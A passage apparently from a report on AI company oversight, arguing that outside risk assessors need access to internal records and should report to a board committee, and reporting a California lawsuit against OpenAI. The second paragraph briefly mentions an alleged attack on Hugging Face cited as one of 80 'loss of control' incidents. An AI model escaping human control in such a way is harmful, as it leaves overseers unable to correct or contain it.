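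An outside assessor of the risk function would need to see the exceptions register, the rejected test results, the risk staff's written opinions and the reports that reached the board. Some of these are sensitive, but most would be far less dangerous if leaked than a model's weights, so secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold them. The assessor should also report to a board committee, so that the managers under review don't receive the findings first and decide what to pass on.

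OpenAI said the November program also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026. That same week, California sued the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, but in a lawsuit a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, including those of employees who were never on an approved list.
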